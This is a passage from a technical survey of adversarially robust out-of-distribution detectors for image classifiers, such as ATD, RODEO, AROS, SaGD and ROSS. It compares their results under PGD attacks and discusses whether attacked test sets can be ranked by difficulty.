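The averages over eight OOD sets also hide large differences between the sets. These results use CIFAR-10 as ID data and compare CIFAR-100 photographs (near-OOD) with MNIST handwritten digits (far-OOD). Both ID and OOD inputs are attacked at 8/255. The OSAD defence trains on attacked ID images and learns to reconstruct the clean versions.

| Detector | CIFAR-100, natural | CIFAR-100, attacked | MNIST, natural | MNIST, attacked |
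|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGAN | 95.0% | 10.1% | 99.4% | 30.3% |
| Vision transformer, relative Mahalanobis | 97.3% | 1.7% | 98.7% | 3.5% |
| HAT, OpenMax | 80.5% | 36.8% | 75.0% | 45.2% |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 79.9% | 18.1% | 86.2% | 55.3% |

For six of the seven earlier detectors with results on individual datasets, AUROC under attack is lower on CIFAR-100 than on MNIST. HAT is one of the six, even though it does better on CIFAR-100 than on MNIST without an attack. Fort tentatively suggested that far-OOD tasks might be more vulnerable. These results suggest the opposite, though MNIST is unusually easy to tell from photographs.

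### Detectors built on vision-language models

Training on far more data doesn't prevent the collapse. *RODEO* tests two detectors based on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. One of them, PLP, has a natural AUROC of 98.4% with CIFAR-10 as ID data and 93.7% with CIFAR-100. Under 1,000-step PGD at 8/255 on both ID and OOD inputs, these fall to 0.1% and 0.0%. The other, EXOE, averages 86.5% on eleven datasets without an attack and 0.3% under attack. These results agree with Fort's result for CLIP, obtained with a much smaller perturbation budget.

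### How ATD works

Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that earlier defences either never saw OOD inputs in training or saw too narrow a selection of them. ATD, the Adversarially Trained Discriminator, adds generated outliers to real ones. It has three parts:

1. A HAT classifier without its last layer turns each image into features. Because HAT trained this classifier on attacked images, small pixel changes should move its features less than those of an ordinary network.
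2. A generator turns random numbers into artificial features and learns to make the discriminator accept them as ID.
3. The discriminator D estimates the probability that a set of features comes from an ID image. It learns to accept attacked ID images and to reject both attacked outliers and generated features.

If f denotes the feature extractor and G the generator, the discriminator maximises the following quantity while the generator minimises it:

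$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \min_{\delta} D(f(x+\delta))\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\log\big(1-\max_{\delta'} D(f(u+\delta'))\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1-D(G(z)))\big]$$

Here x is an ID image, u is a real outlier from a collection of food photographs, and z is the generator's random input. The weight α is 0.5. PGD attacks the images in the first two terms but not the generated features in the third, because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator and a further attack could make training unstable.

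The ablations suggest that the feature extractor matters most. When both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs are attacked, replacing HAT with an ordinary classifier cuts AUROC from 69.3% to 2.9%. Removing the extractor, so that the generator has to produce whole images, reduces AUROC to 56.0% at most. Keeping HAT but training the discriminator without attacks reduces it to 51.1%.

ATD's AUROC also changes little under stronger attacks than the 100-step PGD in the table. AutoAttack lowers it only from 69.3% to 68.8%, and the 1,000-step attack with ten restarts in *RODEO*, which shares some of ATD's developers, gives 69.1%. Given ATOM's history, an attack adapted to ATD could still lower AUROC further.

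### Generating outliers near the training data

RODEO generates training outliers that are meant to be close to the ID data, varied, and clearly not ID. It first finds words similar in meaning to the ID class names, which might include "nail" for a class of screws, and adds descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw". It then adds noise to an ID image, and a diffusion model removes the noise step by step while CLIP steers the image towards the new label. RODEO discards results that still match the ID label too well, then trains a classifier with an extra outlier class on attacked versions of both the ID images and the generated ones.

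On the standard OOD tests, with both in-distribution and OOD inputs attacked at 8/255, RODEO matches ATD for CIFAR-10 (69.5% against 69.1%) and beats it for CIFAR-100 (64.7% against 54.8%). On natural inputs, the two methods score within about a point of each other. The paper's text describes these figures as averages over several OOD sets, but the table's caption mentions only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tested against each other. The text is probably right, since the figures for ATD are nearly equal to the averages its developers reported.

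The paper's theory explains why distant outliers make poor training data. Suppose ID inputs are normally distributed around 0 and test OOD inputs around 4, both with standard deviation 1. A detector trained on outliers around 4 puts its threshold at 2 and misses 2.3% of the test OOD inputs. If the training outliers are around 8 instead, the threshold moves to 4 and the detector misses half the test OOD inputs. An attack that can move each input by 0.5 raises these miss rates to 6.7% and 69.1%.

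In this example, distant outliers cause much of their harm even on natural inputs. The theorem therefore supports using nearby outliers in general and explains only part of the gap between natural and attacked results.

RODEO's ablation replaces the generated outliers with other kinds of outliers and keeps the rest of the method. Each test treats one class of a dataset as ID and the others as OOD. Each cell gives the AUROC on natural inputs, then the AUROC when both ID and OOD inputs are attacked. The attack size is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 2/255 for the head scans.

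| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Head CT scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 64.4% / 15.2% | 60.1% / 11.6% | 59.0% / 0.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3% / 69.3% | 90.0% / 42.8% | 61.8% / 1.3% |
| ImageNet blended with ID images | 59.4% / 30.8% | 59.6% / 1.7% | 54.4% / 20.6% |
| Dream-OOD, another image generator | 58.2% / 24.7% | 80.5% / 51.4% | 69.9% / 1.2% |
| RODEO | 87.4% / 70.2% | 99.4% / 94.6% | 87.3% / 68.6% |

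For CIFAR-10, ordinary ImageNet photographs work almost as well as RODEO's generated outliers. The generated outliers help most when the in-distribution data look nothing like ImageNet, as with digits and medical scans.

The paper combines closeness and variety into a single measure, FDC, to test whether they explain the results. On CIFAR-10, the blended images have a slightly higher FDC than plain ImageNet photographs (3.34 against 3.21), but give less than half the AUROC under attack. Blending may leave too much of the ID image visible, which would teach the network to reject ID inputs. Closeness helps only if the outliers remain clearly OOD, which FDC does not measure.

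### Replacing outlier images with stable features

*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) avoids outlier images. Its detector, AROS, trains a classifier on attacked ID images and fits a normal distribution to the features of each class. It then samples points that are very unlikely under these distributions and uses them as artificial OOD features.

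The next layer changes the features z over time according to dz/dt = h(z). AROS learns h so that ID and artificial OOD features settle at separate stable points, and a final layer pushes these points apart. Small disturbances near a stable point shrink. For example, if dz/dt = −2(z − 1), the stable point is 1, and a disturbance of 0.1 falls to about 0.014 after one unit of time.

The stability theorem guarantees that sufficiently small disturbances die out, but not that a pixel change of 8/255 produces a small enough disturbance, so AROS still needs testing under attack. Mirzaei and Mathis attacked both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs with 1,000-step PGD. They report that AROS reached an AUROC of 80.1% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, compared with 37.8% for the best earlier method. With the two datasets swapped, the figures were 67.0% and 29.0%. No earlier detector in their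 comparison stayed above 50% at 8/255.

These are near-OOD tasks. If Mirzaei and Mathis's best earlier result covers ATD and RODEO, both detectors score far lower on near-OOD images than their averages of almost 70%.

### Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, also train without outlier images. They argue that attacked training images make it hard for a network to settle on good weights, because the training loss changes sharply with small changes to those weights. Their method, SaGD, works as follows:

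1. It attacks each training image with Jitter, an attack on the classifier. Jitter rescales the logits, adds random noise to the output, and looks for the pixel change that moves this output furthest from the correct label.
2. The network places each image in two curved spaces. On a sphere, it pulls images towards the centre of their class and pushes the centres apart. In a hyperbolic space, which suits classes with a tree-like structure, it pulls images of the same class together.
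3. Before each update, the method finds the small change in the weights that would raise the loss most, and uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights. This step, called RSAM, favours weights around which the loss is flat.
4. The OOD score is the distance from an image's features to those of its k-th nearest training image.

Li and colleagues average their results over six OOD sets, without separating near-OOD from far-OOD sets. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for both ID and OOD inputs. Each cell lists FPR95, then AUROC.

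| Test | SaGD, CIFAR-10 | ATD, CIFAR-10 | SaGD, CIFAR-100 | ATD, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 22.46% / 95.77% | 27.46% / 94.15% | 50.89% / 87.26% | 63.04% / 82.90% |
| PGD | 28.69% / 94.70% | 57.04% / 79.63% | 48.31% / 88.13% | 73.79% / 66.18% |
| Jitter | 26.43% / 95.05% | 43.61% / 87.60% | 47.63% / 88.15% | 64.90% / 80.07% |
| FGSM | 37.19% / 92.99% | 37.56% / 90.70% | 52.51% / 86.78% | 70.38% / 76.37% |

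SaGD seems to perform almost as well on attacked inputs as on natural ones, but the attacks were probably aimed at the classifier rather than the OOD score. Li and colleagues took them from a standard toolbox of classifier attacks and do not state that they adapted them to target the score. On CIFAR-100, PGD and Jitter even improve SaGD's FPR95, which an effective attack on the score should not do. A version of SaGD trained on PGD images instead of Jitter ones has an AUROC of 60.31% on natural inputs and 95.19% under FGSM.

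ATOM's results support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 72.56% for it under PGD on both ID and OOD inputs, whereas Azizmalayeri and colleagues found 6.7% at the same budget when they attacked the detection score. They also found that OSAD's detection AUROC stayed close to its natural level, at 81.3%, when they attacked its classifier through the ID images, but fell to 54.4% when they attacked the detector directly.

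SaGD's figures are therefore good evidence that it resists attacks on the classifier, when attacked ID images still count as ID. They don't show that it would withstand an attack on its own score.

### Smoothing a score with random noise

ROSS, the detector in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, needs no retraining. It adds random noise to 25 copies of an input and gives each copy an ordinary OOD score. It then takes the median of these scores, s_med, and measures their spread by the median absolute deviation, m, which is the median distance of the scores from s_med. With the sign changed so that a higher score means "more likely OOD", the final score is:

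$$s_{\mathrm{ROSS}} = s_{\mathrm{med}} - \frac{\lambda}{m}\,\max(0,\; \tau - s_{\mathrm{med}})$$

The median-score threshold τ accepts 95% of ID validation images, and λ is 0.05. Suppose τ is 2 and five noisy copies score 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 4.0. The median is 1.2 and m is 0.1, so ROSS subtracts (0.05/0.1) × (2 − 1.2) = 0.4, and the final score is 0.8. The outlying 4.0 has no influence. If the median were the same but m were 0.5, the final score would be 1.12.

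ROSS gives this bonus for stability only to inputs below τ, because some far-OOD inputs have OOD scores that are high but very stable. With GEN, a score based on the entropy of the softmax output, its natural AUROC averages as follows:

| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.8% | 68.9% |
| ImageNet | 77.2% | 88.9% |

The results under attack combine the near-OOD and far-OOD sets. Each attack uses 40 PGD steps and perturbs either the ID inputs or the OOD inputs, not both. Each cell gives AUROC first with the ID inputs attacked, then with the OOD inputs attacked.

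| ID data and budget | GEN alone | ROSS with GEN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.01% / 56.93% | 78.75% / 78.78% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 52.36% / 24.07% | 71.95% / 71.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 26.04% / 3.51% | 56.85% / 54.32% |
| CIFAR-100, 4/255 | 23.24% / 23.29% | 56.66% / 57.69% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 3.69% / 5.87% | 43.73% / 43.94% |

ROSS protects about equally against attacks on ID inputs and attacks on OOD inputs. PRO's protection is uneven because it pushes every input's score in the same direction. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PRO with GEN reaches 55.99% when the ID inputs are attacked but only 10.54% when the OOD inputs are.

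ROSS still ends up close to chance at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and below chance on CIFAR-100. These attacks also target the ordinary score, not ROSS. The developers tried attacking ROSS itself by averaging gradients over the random noise, which was about 3 AUROC points less damaging than attacking the ordinary score. They used five noisy copies at 4/255, so a better-adapted attack could still do more harm.

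The stability bonus probably contributes little to this protection. It only lowers the scores of inputs already below τ, so a system that uses τ as its threshold would accept the same inputs with or without the bonus, whether or not they had been attacked.

On natural CIFAR-10 tests, the paper reports an FPR95 of 45.77% for ROSS and 53.79% for the median alone. A drop this large would be hard to explain with a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so the figures probably use the version of FPR95 that fixes the share of OOD inputs caught. The bonus raises AUROC by 1 point on CIFAR-10 and by almost nothing on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The paper doesn't report results for the median alone on attacked inputs.

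### What defences cost on natural inputs

Comparing versions of the same method gives a fair estimate of the performance loss, since different detectors also use different networks. The attacks in this table have a budget of 8/255.

| Change | Natural AUROC | Attacked AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ATD: train the discriminator on attacked images | 94.7% → 94.3% | 51.1% → 69.3% (both sides) |
| SaGD: add Jitter training and RSAM | 96.11% → 95.77% | 72.02% → 94.70% (probably the classifier) |
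| ROSS: raise the noise level from 0.025 to 0.1 | 91.15% → 84.72% | 18.94% → 54.32% (OOD side) |
| ROSS: raise the noise level from 0.1 to 0.25 | 84.72% → 58.84% | 54.32% → 50.46% (OOD side) |

Training ATD's discriminator on attacked inputs barely reduces its performance on natural ones, although both versions use the HAT extractor, which is already somewhat robust. Jitter training alone raises SaGD's natural FPR95 from 21.60% to 30.32%, and adding RSAM brings it back down to 22.46%. For ROSS, moderate noise improves performance on attacked inputs but clearly reduces it on natural ones, while too much noise reduces both. Its natural AUROC is more than 6 points lower at the chosen noise level of 0.1 than at 0.025, although its developers call the loss at 0.1 minimal.

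The earlier evidence is just as varied. Adding attacked outliers to ATOM's training slightly improved its natural FPR95, while GOOD's strictest certificate lowered natural AUROC by more than 20 points. Improving performance on attacked inputs therefore does not have a fixed effect on performance on natural ones.

Vision-language models may lose much of their accuracy on unaltered images when they are defended against attacks after training. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that two methods that adapted CLIP by training it on attacked images lowered its accuracy by about 45 and 50 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered images that ResNet-50 gets wrong. When the same paper trained CLIP on attacked images from the start, accuracy on clean data was on par with or better than ordinary CLIP's. These results are for classification, so they show only that a detector's loss could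 be large and may depend on when the defence begins.

### Why the gap exists

One explanation is that a score can separate typical inputs well and still change steeply around each of them. For a small L∞ budget ε, the largest fall in an input's OOD score is approximately:

$$s(x) - \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} s(x+\delta) \;\approx\; \epsilon\,\lVert\nabla s(x)\rVert_1$$

The last factor is the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixel values. Two detectors could both have normally distributed natural scores with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 for ID and 3 for OOD inputs. Both would have an AUROC of 98%, and tests on natural inputs couldn't distinguish them because such tests don't measure the gradients. If the sum is 10 for one detector, an attack at 8/255 lowers its OOD scores by about 0.3 and its AUROC to 97%. If the sum is 100 for the other, the same attack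 lowers its OOD scores by about 3.1 and its AUROC to 46%. Attacking the ID inputs as well doubles the shift and lowers the second detector's AUROC to about 1%.

The ablations broadly support this explanation. ATD depends heavily on features that resist pixel changes, and ROSS improves when it averages out steep local changes. However, the test of ATD's feature extractor doesn't isolate the effect on attacked inputs, because the ordinary extractor also lowered AUROC on natural inputs, from 94.3% to 70.6%.

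The ROSS paper proposes that scores are less stable around OOD inputs than around ID inputs. With GEN on CIFAR-10, instability alone detects OOD inputs with an AUROC of 70.45%. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the AUROC is only 34.35% and 38.44%, because the ID scores were usually less stable. Instability can therefore explain why attacks work, but it is not a reliable sign that an input is OOD.

Another explanation is that the outliers used in training don't cover the whole boundary around the ID data. RODEO's ablation supports this for digits and head scans, where changing only the outliers raises AUROC under attack by more than 50 points. But this can't be the whole explanation, because HAT, which trains without outliers, scores higher on CIFAR-10 than ALOE, which trains on attacked outliers (32.5% versus 28.7%, using the softmax score with both ID and OOD inputs attacked at 8/255).

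The two explanations are compatible. Good outliers help place the boundary correctly, and a flatter score makes it harder for an attacker to push an input across that boundary. In RODEO's theoretical example, the same small attack raised the error rate by 4 points with well-placed outliers and by 19 points with distant ones.

### Whether these attacks are realistic

Critics can object that white-box attacks with a norm limit are rare in deployment. The attacker needs the network's weights, knowledge of how the detector computes its score, and control over exact pixel values. Someone who can only put an object in front of a camera lacks that control, and someone who can upload a file may find it easier to make a large, visible change.

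The objection is strongest when both kinds of input are attacked, because few attackers control both the OOD inputs and other people's ID inputs. Azizmalayeri and colleagues agree that attacking one kind at a time is more reasonable in practice, and include the test on both to show how far the scores can move.

The usual reply is that these attacks search for the worst case, which average performance on natural inputs doesn't show. Secrecy is also a weak defence if the detector uses a network with public weights, as many post-hoc detectors do. An attacker may not even need the weights, as Yoon and colleagues' black-box attack on Outlier Exposure showed.

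There is weaker evidence that black-box attacks work against defended detectors. Azizmalayeri and colleagues computed FGSM perturbations on seven other detectors and applied them to ATD's inputs. Even when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs were perturbed, ATD's AUROC stayed at 86.5% or higher, compared with 69.3% under the direct attack. ROSS's developers report that black-box attacks could not reliably degrade its score at perturbation budgets up to 8/255. White-box results may therefore greatly overstate the harm an attacker without access to the model could do to these detectors.

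The importance of results on attacked inputs depends on who supplies the inputs. People who gain from getting an image past a content filter can try repeatedly, so the filter's operator should treat a white-box failure as a serious warning. For a camera that sorts fruit, results on natural and corrupted inputs better predict everyday errors.

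## Whether attacked test sets can be ranked by difficulty

An FPR95 of 20% is good on a hard attacked set but poor on an easy one. Natural OOD sets are roughly graded, for example as near-OOD or far-OOD, but attacked sets aren't. To rank attacked sets, researchers would need a criterion that scores each one, with a higher score meaning a harder set.

### What a common criterion would need

A test set's difficulty value must not depend on the detector being tested, because otherwise each detector would have its own ranking. Galil and colleagues accept separate rankings for natural images and grade classes for each model individually.

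Values must also be comparable across base sets and kinds of change, so that one scale covers house numbers altered by PGD and landscapes in fog. Finally, testers must be able to compute the values. For most networks, they can't compute the exact worst-case false positive rate because they can't try every allowed change.

| Candidate | Independent of the tested detector? | Comparable across base sets and kinds of change? | Computable? |
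|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Yes | No, it measures the size of a change, not its effect | Yes |
| Performance lost by reference detectors | Yes, but it depends on the choice of reference detectors | Partly, since every set gets a value on the same scale | Yes, but a weak attack understates the loss |
| Smallest change that crosses the threshold | No | Only for changes measured in the same norm | Rarely; attacks give an upper limit and certificates a lower one |
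| Inclusion of one perturbation set in another | Yes | Only for the same base set, and only if one perturbation set contains the other | Often, by a short calculation |
| Certified bound | No | Only for changes that the certificate covers | Yes, but it is usually useless without special training |

None of the five meets all three requirements. The budget is the easiest to compute, but it limits only how much the attacker may change a picture, and changes of the same size can have very different effects. Under the same budget, ATOM rejected almost all cropped LSUN scenes but accepted about half of the shrunken ones. A pixel budget also can't be compared with a 45-degree limit on rotation.

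Reference detectors avoid this problem because a drop of 30 AUROC points means the same for fog as for pixel changes. The tester attacks a fixed panel of known detectors and averages their drops. The result depends on which detectors are on the panel, and a new detector may have quite different weaknesses.

For an OOD input x, let r(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the detector accept it. These sizes give more detail than the worst-case false positive rate at a single budget ε, which is the share of OOD inputs with r(x) of at most ε. If three pictures have r(x) values of 1/255, 3/255 and 10/255, the rate is 33% at a budget of 2/255 and 67% at 8/255. However, r(x) depends on the detector as well as the picture, so the same picture has a different value for each detector.

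A certified bound has the same limitation. It also can't be used to rank the test sets for ATOM or Outlier Exposure, because both have a guaranteed AUROC of 0% on every set.

### A larger perturbation set is never easier

Inclusion is the only candidate that gives a result for every detector. Take one detector, one threshold τ and one base set, and suppose that Ω₁(x) is contained in Ω₂(x) for every OOD input x. Then for each x:

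$$\max_{\delta \in \Omega_1(x)} \mathbf{1}\{s(x+\delta) < \tau\} \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in \Omega_2(x)} \mathbf{1}\{s(x+\delta) < \tau\}$$

Both sides are either 0 or 1. If the left side is 0, the inequality holds. If the left side is 1, some change in Ω₁(x) makes the detector accept the picture. That change is also in Ω₂(x), so the right side is 1 too. Averaging over the base set preserves the inequality, so the exact worst-case false positive rate under Ω₂ is at least as high as under Ω₁.

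Similar reasoning applies to AUROC. The lowest OOD score that an attacker can reach in the larger set is no higher than in the smaller one, so AUROC can't rise if the ID inputs stay the same.

Inclusion can also order some sets that use different norms. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by ε produces a change of L2 size ε√3072, or about 55ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 1.0 therefore allows every L∞ change of up to about 0.018, or 4.6/255. The set with this L2 budget is at least as hard for every detector as the L∞ sets with budgets of 0.001, 1/255 and 0.01, because it includes all the changes they allow.

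The L2 set with a budget of 1.0 does not contain the L∞ set with a budget of 8/255. The L∞ set does not contain the L2 set either, since an L2 budget of 1.0 lets an attacker change a single value from 0 to 1. Both sets contain the set with a budget of 0.01, but inclusion can't establish which of the two is harder.

The result also depends on resolution. For 224 by 224 pixel images, an L2 budget of 1.0 includes all perturbations within an L∞ budget only if that L∞ budget is at most about 0.0026, which is less than 1/255.

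When neither set contains the other, no order can hold for every detector. Suppose Ω₁(x) contains a change δ* that Ω₂(x) lacks, and a detector wrongly accepts x + δ* but classifies every other picture correctly. If x is the only base picture, the false positive rate is 100% under Ω₁ and 0% under Ω₂. Swapping the roles of the two sets gives a second detector for which Ω₂ is harder.

These detectors are artificial, and real detectors often share errors, so a ranking could still hold for all the detectors now in use. A new detector design could overturn that ranking.

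### Why measured results can break the order

The proof is about the most harmful allowed change, but a tester has only the change that the search found. A larger perturbation set contains more harmful changes, but it can also be harder to search.

Suppose the threshold is 1.645. With a budget of 4/255, PGD lowers a picture's OOD score to 1.5, and the detector accepts it. With a budget of 8/255 and larger steps, PGD follows a different path and stops at 1.8, so the detector flags the picture. The measured false positive rate falls, but the true rate can't have fallen, because the larger budget still allows the change that gave 1.5.

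A tester can keep the measured rate from falling as the budget grows by carrying over the best change found at each smaller budget as a candidate for the next. This guarantees the order of the results, but all of them may still be far below the true worst case.

The order can also fail to hold if the detector changes between tests. For example, the proof doesn't apply when a paper trains a separate network for each budget, because the results then come from different detectors.

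### Two detectors that disagree about which attack is harder

The ranking can reverse even with ordinary detectors. For example, consider an OOD input with two features, both equal to 3. Detector A uses the first feature as its OOD score, detector B uses the second, and detector C uses their average. All three flag inputs that score above 1.645. One attack can lower the first feature by 2, and another can lower the second by 2.

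| Attack | Input | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3) | 3, flags | 3, flags | 3, flags |
| Lower the first feature | (1, 3) | 1, accepts | 3, flags | 2, flags |
| Lower the second feature | (3, 1) | 3, flags | 1, accepts | 2, flags |
| Lower both | (1, 1) | 1, accepts | 1, accepts | 1, accepts |

The first attack defeats only detector A and the second defeats only detector B, so neither is harder for every detector. They can't be ranked by budget either, because both changes have size 2 in the L∞ and L2 norms.

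A panel of reference detectors doesn't resolve the tie either. If the panel consists of A and B, each attack defeats one of them. Adding a third detector that relies on the first feature makes the first attack look harder, because it now defeats two of the three, even though neither attack has changed.

If an attacker may choose either change, the perturbation set contains both original sets. It is at least as hard for every detector as either original, and it lets the attacker defeat both A and B, but not C. C accepts the input only if the attacker lowers both features at once.

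Measured results contain similar reversals, such as the opposite effects of PGD and FGSM on the Mahalanobis and energy detectors. Gursoy and Mansard's detailed results give another clear example. The table shows how well the energy score and TriScore's consistency signal separated attacked ID images from clean ones. The consistency signal is based on mirrored and cropped copies of the image. C&W, the Carlini–Wagner attack, searches for a small L2 change that causes a wrong label. Lower AUROC values mean a harder attack.

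| Attack | Energy, ResNet-50 | Consistency, ResNet-50 | Energy, RegNet | Consistency, RegNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 49.83% | 69.98% | 71.83% | 62.42% |
| C&W | 59.55% | 56.67% | 66.25% | 54.88% |
| DeepFool | 60.95% | 57.61% | 66.17% | 54.85% |
| FGSM | 73.49% | 67.80% | 73.27% | 63.18% |

On the ResNet-50, AutoAttack is harder than C&W for the energy score but much easier for the consistency signal. This is probably because AutoAttack produces confident wrong answers, which have ordinary energy scores but often change when the image is mirrored.

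Across all ten attacks, the rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.62 on the ResNet-50, so attacks that are hard for one score tend to be easy for the other. On RegNet it is about 0.85, so the two scores rank the attacks similarly. Some detectors can therefore share a ranking on some networks. But the ranking may not carry over to another network even for the same score, since the energy score's rankings on the ResNet-50 and RegNet have a correlation of about zero.

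### Fixed and regenerated attacked sets

A tester can make a fixed set by attacking one model and testing every detector on the same altered pictures, or a regenerated set by rerunning the attack against each detector.

With a fixed set, everyone sees the same pictures, and later researchers can reproduce the test without rerunning the attack. Its weakness is that a change chosen to fool one model may do little to another. If δ_g(x) is the change made against model g, then for any other detector f with threshold τ_f:

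$$\Pr_{x \sim Q}\big[s_f(x+\delta_g(x)) < \tau_f\big] \;\le\; \Pr_{x \sim Q}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Omega(x)} s_f(x+\delta) < \tau_f\Big]$$

The fixed set thus gives only a lower bound on the worst-case false positive rate. A detector can do well on the set either because it resists attacks or because it differs from g. The set also puts g at a disadvantage, just as ImageNet-O disadvantages the ResNet-50 used to select its images.

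*RAID* (2025) takes the fixed approach in the neighbouring field of detecting AI-generated images. It provides pictures from four text-to-image models, altered by an ensemble attack, which targets several models together so that one set works against many detectors. The paper reports that the pictures transfer well to seven different detectors.

*RAID* describes the result as a worst-case benchmark for screening detectors. The set is useful for screening because a detector that fails on it is certainly vulnerable. But "worst-case" is too strong for a new detector, because an attack aimed directly at that detector could lower its performance further.

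A fixed test set understates the damage from a direct attack less when the tested detector is similar to the one the set was made to evade. Gursoy and Mansard altered images to evade TriScore and found that many of them also evaded the energy score, the softmax score, GEN and two others. All of these detectors use the same classifier, which makes such transfer more likely. ATD's performance fell much less on images altered to evade other detectors than under a direct attack.

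Karunanayake and colleagues describe an attack by Kaya and colleagues that tries to avoid depending on a particular detector. It makes the network's internal features for altered pictures statistically similar to those for natural ones, rather than lowering one detector's score. It does this at every layer at once, since pictures that look ordinary at one layer may stand out at another. The attack evaded four detectors of adversarial examples, two detectors of dataset shift and one OOD detector.

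With an L∞ budget of 0.01, the attack raised the energy detector's FPR95 to 95%, the value for a detector with no skill. This is expected if the attack succeeds, because no score computed from the features can separate two groups whose features have the same distribution. An attack on the score itself can push FPR95 above 95%. A fixed test set made by matching features could be hard for many detectors that use the same network, but it may not be hard for detectors that use a different network, because the features differ.

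Regenerated sets give each detector different images, which exploit its own weaknesses. The comparison can still be fair if every detector gets the same base set and perturbation set, because each detector then has a well-defined worst-case false positive rate. However, the search comes closer to that rate on some detectors than on others, so a low measured rate may mean that the detector is robust or that PGD got stuck, as it apparently did on ATOM.

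The two approaches work well together. A tester can score the pictures from a fixed set, use them as starting points for a new search against the detector, and keep the most damaging version of each picture. The resulting rate is at least as high as the rate on the fixed set. The fixed-set rate can be compared across papers, while the new rate is closer to the detector's worst case. The new rate does not measure the difficulty of the set itself, because it is specific to one detector.

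### How much current protocols vary

Papers on attacked OOD inputs don't share a base set, a budget or a norm. Karunanayake and colleagues summarise 17 works on robust OOD detection, which fall into these groups:

| Changes allowed | Works | OOD data in the summary | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.001 | 1 | CIFAR-100 | Attacked and guaranteed AUROC |
| L∞, 1/255 | 2 | CIFAR-10 in one, a mix of scenes, textures and house numbers in the other | FPR95, AUROC |
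| L∞, 0.01 | 4 | SVHN, alone or with CIFAR-100 and LSUN | FPR95, attacked and guaranteed AUROC |
| L∞, 8/255 | 5 | From SVHN alone to a mix of digits, scenes, birds and flowers | FPR95, AUROC, attack success rate |
| L2, 1.0 | 2 | SVHN, CIFAR-100, LSUN, ImageNet | AUROC |
| No norm budget | 3 | Corrupted, generated or patched images | FPR95, AUROC, detection rate |

The largest L∞ budget is about 31 times the smallest. A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one 8-bit brightness step, so rounding an altered picture to 8-bit values would remove the attack. The works without a norm budget can't be placed on this scale.

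Even two entries with the same budget may not be comparable. The survey lists AUROCs of 88.94% for ATOM and 69.30% for ATD, both on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of 8/255. These figures don't show that ATOM is more robust, because ATOM's comes from a test that altered only the OOD inputs, while ATD's comes from a test that altered both in-distribution and OOD inputs. ATOM did far worse than ATD when both were altered. The OOD sets and the details of the attack's search also differed.

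Attack budgets are also hard to compare when the pixel range is missing. In the summary of work on classifier attacks, one entry lists an L∞ budget of 30/128 without giving the range. This is about 60/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but if they run from −1 to 1, it is equivalent to about 30/255 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Karunanayake and colleagues conclude that the best current method is hard to identify because the field has no standard evaluation. Their table supports this conclusion well.

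### Standards for classifiers and for detectors

Researchers who test classifiers have a more settled procedure. AutoAttack standardises the search for adversarial inputs. Lorenz and colleagues describe it as a set of four attacks, two of which are versions of PGD. The tester chooses the norm and the budget and leaves the other settings at their standard values. Results can then be compared in a standard way on RobustBench, which has a public leaderboard for each combination of dataset, norm and budget.

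RobustBench tests every classifier under the same rules, using AutoAttack to generate new altered pictures for each one from the same base images. The leaderboard ranks classifiers, which doesn't require grading the difficulty of a test set.

Even this procedure is open to doubt. Lorenz and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether AutoAttack is better than PGD. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes current robustness tests as unreliable and introduces AttackBench, which compares gradient-based attacks on classifiers by effectiveness and efficiency. AttackBench helps testers choose a strong attack, but it does not rank test sets.

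AutoAttack can't be used on an OOD detector without changes, because its standard version tries to change the classifier's label, and an image with a wrong label can still have a high OOD score. In Gursoy and Mansard's results, the energy score's AUROC under AutoAttack is within 0.04 percentage points of its AUROC under APGD-CE, one of AutoAttack's four parts, on all four networks. This is probably because AutoAttack runs its parts in sequence and stops attacking an image once its label is wrong. On an undefended classifier, the first part causes nearly every image to be mislabeled, so the other three add almost nothing. An attack on a detector should instead run every part on the OOD score and keep the lowest score for each image.

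OpenOOD is a benchmark for natural inputs, much as RobustBench is for classifiers. Zhang and colleagues developed version 1.5 because inconsistent evaluations made progress hard to track. It supplies ID and OOD datasets, trained networks, evaluation code and a leaderboard.

None of the six OOD-detection benchmarks on OpenOOD's project page uses attacked inputs. GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, an automatic copy of the project's documentation from June 2026, lists the same six benchmarks and gives version 1.5, from 2023, as the latest release. The two ImageNet benchmarks include corrupted images, but these are ID images that a detector should accept.

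The OpenOOD software has scripts for attacking ImageNet images, which Gursoy and Mansard extended for their own tests. These scripts alter ID images to fool the classifier, so they don't produce attacked OOD inputs. The attacked datasets that Lorenz and colleagues added to OpenOOD don't include such inputs either. Lorenz and colleagues hope their datasets will become a standard benchmark, and fixed settings would make results on classifier attacks easier to compare.

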